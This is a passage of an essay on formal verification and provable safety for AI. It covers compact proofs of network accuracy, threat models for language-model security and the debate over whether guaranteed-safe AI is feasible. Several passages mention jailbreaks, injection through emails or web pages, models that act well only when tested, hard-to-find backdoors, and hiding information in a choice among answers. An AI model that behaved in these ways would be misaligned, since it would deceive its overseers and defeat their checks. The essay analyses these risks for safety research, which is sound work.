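A policy is also much easier to write for payments than for advice, because an engineer can list approved accounts but nobody has a list of harmless sentences. CaMeL's guarantee is therefore strongest for agents that could do harm mostly through actions, such as spending money or sending files.

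### Proofs from an explanation of the network

Other researchers use mechanistic interpretability to try to work out how a trained network computes its answers, for instance by finding which parts of it compare two numbers. Gross and colleagues turned such explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

Researchers trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. A computer can run the network on every list and count the correct answers, which proves the network's accuracy even if nobody understands how it works. But each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64, so this method soon becomes impractical.

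An explanation of how the network works can reduce the work. Suppose researchers find that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. To simplify somewhat, they can then calculate how much the smaller number in each pair could interfere with the larger one, and there are only about 4,000 pairs. If the total interference in a list could not change the output even in the worst case, the answer is correct, and researchers don't have to run the network on that list.

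The result is a lower bound on accuracy. A bound close to the real accuracy indicates that the explanation captures what the network does. A poor explanation leaves a lot of possible interference, which weakens the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for judging explanations produced by any method.

Gross and colleagues identified a serious obstacle to proofs about larger networks. No explanation accounts for every trained value exactly, and a proof must allow for the unexplained remainders combining in the worst way. If 100 remainders of size 0.1 all have the same sign, their total has size 10, but if their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 1 in size. With more layers, the worst case can grow until the bound is useless, even though the network works well.

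Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about the typical case. That would probably help with larger networks, but it is less suited to defending against attackers, who search for the inputs where the remainders do not cancel.

The networks in this study had a single layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model. In a 2024 follow-up, Wilson Wu and colleagues analysed networks with one hidden layer that combine elements of a mathematical group. For the group they focused on, their method took about a third as long as checking every input, and it proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* also lists a 2025 study by Jaburi and colleagues in the same line of work. These networks are still very small compared with language models, which have dozens of layers and billions of trained values.

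Even with better methods, the specification would remain a problem. Everyone agrees on which of four numbers is the largest, so the network's output can be compared with a correct answer, but there is no such agreement on what counts as safe behavior. The proof also bounds only average accuracy. A network that is 99.9% accurate on these lists still fails on nearly 17,000 of them, any one of which could be enough for an attacker.

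### Three unknowns in a threat model for language models

Researchers who attack and defend machine-learning systems have struggled with these issues for years. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with image classifiers. There, the attacker had a clear goal, which was to make the classifier give a wrong label, and a clear limit, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255. After a decade, researchers still have not fully solved those problems.

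What counts as harm from a language model is often unclear. Researchers studying jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, first searched the output for certain phrases. They now usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. According to Rando and colleagues, many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can also score almost perfectly and still miss the harmful answers that the judge misses.

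People cannot always tell whether an output is harmful. Someone without the right expertise may not know whether instructions for a bomb would work. Answers that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, so a specification applied to each answer separately would not rule out the harm. A model that refuses every request meets any specification that only forbids harmful output, so a useful specification must also describe what the model should do.

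Rando and colleagues consider the opposite view, that jailbreaks might be easier to define than misclassified images, because an image classifier has to label each picture correctly, whereas a language model must only never explain how to build explosives. The language model's specification would be shorter, but it would still have to cover every way of giving the explanation, including other languages, codes and fictional stories.

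It is also unclear who the adversary is. If it is the user, the attacker can type anything and try again after every refusal, so the attack isn't limited to something like a small change to a picture. If the model's weights are public, the user can also retrain it. If the adversary is a third party who controls an email or a web page, the user's request is trustworthy, and CaMeL can use it to set the plan in advance. A proof against one of these adversaries may offer no protection against the other.

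The adversary could also be the model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues worry that a system might detect when people are testing it and behave well only then. They also cite work on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. The usual division between a system and its attacker then no longer applies, because both are the same network.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) proposes a partial answer for tasks with a formal solution. If a task has 1,024 equally good solutions, the AI's choice among them could carry 10 bits of hidden information, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a proof shows that only one solution is acceptable, the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. The argument suits tasks such as finding an optimal schedule, although many of them have several equally good solutions. An essay or a conversation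 has no single correct form. Ammann's looser alternative, a limit on how much information the choice can carry, also requires a formal definition of an acceptable answer.

The remaining unknown is how a system's surroundings will change after release. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A million safe miles before that change would be weaker evidence of safety after it. Language models also change. Rando and colleagues note that companies don't always announce updates to their models, so researchers may not know which version they have tested.

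Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for some of this uncertainty. Suppose a proof establishes that a system always meets its specification in the world model, and that the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The chance that the real system meets the specification for n steps is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Somebody must also estimate ε, and the proof does not help with that. For this reason, they would let a system run only for a limited time before it must pass verification again.

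One of ARIA's initial assumptions about the surroundings in its programme was that AI with dangerous as well as beneficial uses might not become openly available. ARIA later wrote that rapid progress had falsified this.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether a study demonstrates a real danger or investigates a precise problem, not that they stop the work. They think studying precise problems is the better route to scientific progress. They also distinguish between making most attacks fail and making every attack fail. Newer models had improved on the first measure but hardly on the second, which is the one a formal guarantee concerns.

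### The dispute over feasibility

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs will not provide strong protection against major AI threats in the near future. For example, engineers used formal verification to check for internal errors in the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but this did not guarantee a safe landing or rule out a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so most of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

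Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but disagrees that a guarantee must offer either certainty or only an estimate. A proof can also set an upper limit on the probability of failure, or cover only a short period. The two sides are closer on this point than the tone of the debate suggests. Removing a fifth of the risk from a Mars mission would be very valuable, as long as nobody claims that the whole landing has been verified.

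They disagree more sharply about how much of the world anyone can model. Dickson considers machines that make DNA to order, which somebody might use to produce a new virus. Dickson argues that scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to predict the virus's effects precisely. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and points out that biologists don't yet know what much of our RNA does.

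A reader who commented on Dickson's article called this a straw man. Dalrymple and colleagues had also proposed the narrower goal of a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That goal requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulation of a body, so the objection is partly fair. But the narrower guarantee does not cover a virus that isn't on the list, and new viruses are a large part of why people worry about AI in biology.

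Dickson also argues that a simulation would need detailed measurements of its starting conditions, which nobody can make for a human brain or body. Ammann replies that a cautious model does not need them, because it can be used to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. This is correct, but such a limit can be true and still too loose to prove anything useful, as can the ranges that neural-network verifiers calculate.

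Ammann's main illustration is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The engineers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that this simplification has no certified limit on its error. The robot is evidence that rough models can be useful, but a guarantee needs a model whose errors never make the system look safer than it is.

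People are harder to model than a material like rubber. Ammann says the approach is meant for AI that might be able to exploit human psychology, which would make it unsafe to talk to directly. One commenter asked how anybody could build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A model that allows people to respond in any way would be cautious, but almost no conversation would be provably safe in it. Restricting the AI to formal tasks would avoid the problem, but it would also rule out much of what people use language models for.

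Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that adequate world models are possible. An AI can only carry out a complicated dangerous plan if it can predict the results of its actions, so if such an AI exists, a sufficiently accurate model does too. This argument shows less than it seems to, because the AI's predictions might be in a form that people cannot inspect, and the proposal depends on people checking the model. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the model allows.

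Ammann's best argument about specifications is that engineers don't need to define safety as a whole. They can pair an advanced controller with a simple, trusted backup, and prove only that the backup can always recover from whatever the advanced controller does next. A drone could then fly efficiently most of the time and switch to the backup before it gets into trouble. This works where the system has a safe state it can return to, but a backup can't retract dangerous information that a chatbot has already given somebody.

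Ammann would also monitor the running system and switch to the backup when observations no longer fit the world model. In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on a model is more useful when somebody checks whether the model still fits, but the monitor has to detect the mismatch before harm occurs.

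The two sides also disagreed about how much AI would help. Dickson expected AI to do little for formal verification until it was too late, while Ammann expected it to make both modelling and proving much easier. The machine-written proofs of 2026 support Ammann's prediction about proving. They are weaker evidence about modelling, because an AI can use a proof checker to find out immediately whether a proof is valid, but no comparable checker exists for a model of human behaviour.

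Hatfield-Dodds also objected that supporters cite well-understood, closed settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general-purpose AI to argue that it is necessary. This objection has held up best, as ARIA has moved towards cybersecurity, and software is one of those closed settings. ARIA gave its own reasons for the move and did not cite its critics. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself.

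Ammann claimed only that the approach deserved serious investment, not that it would certainly succeed or remove every risk. The critics' arguments do not refute that claim. Supporters are also right that any other method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world too, and that their method requires people to write those assumptions down. This makes the assumptions easier to challenge, but somebody still has to find out whether they are true.

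### What developers rely on instead

Developers release language models and agents without proving that they are safe. They argue for safety using test results, monitoring and reasoning about what a model is capable of doing. Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 assesses three kinds of catastrophic risk, including misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

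Outside reviewers examine some of these arguments. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and received an unredacted version. Anthropic also sent METR a revised version that month, and METR expected the public report to change to match it.

Readers of a redacted report cannot check the missing evidence, so they have to rely on the reviewers' judgement. Anyone who has a machine-checked proof can run the checker on it, but they still have to judge the assumptions.

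Developers can also argue that a model is not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Unlike the proposed proofs, this argument does not need a complete definition of harm. If a model cannot carry out any catastrophic plan, it matters less exactly which plans count as catastrophic or whether the model would attempt them. But developers are working to make their models more capable, so they have to make the argument again for each new model, and eventually it will be false.
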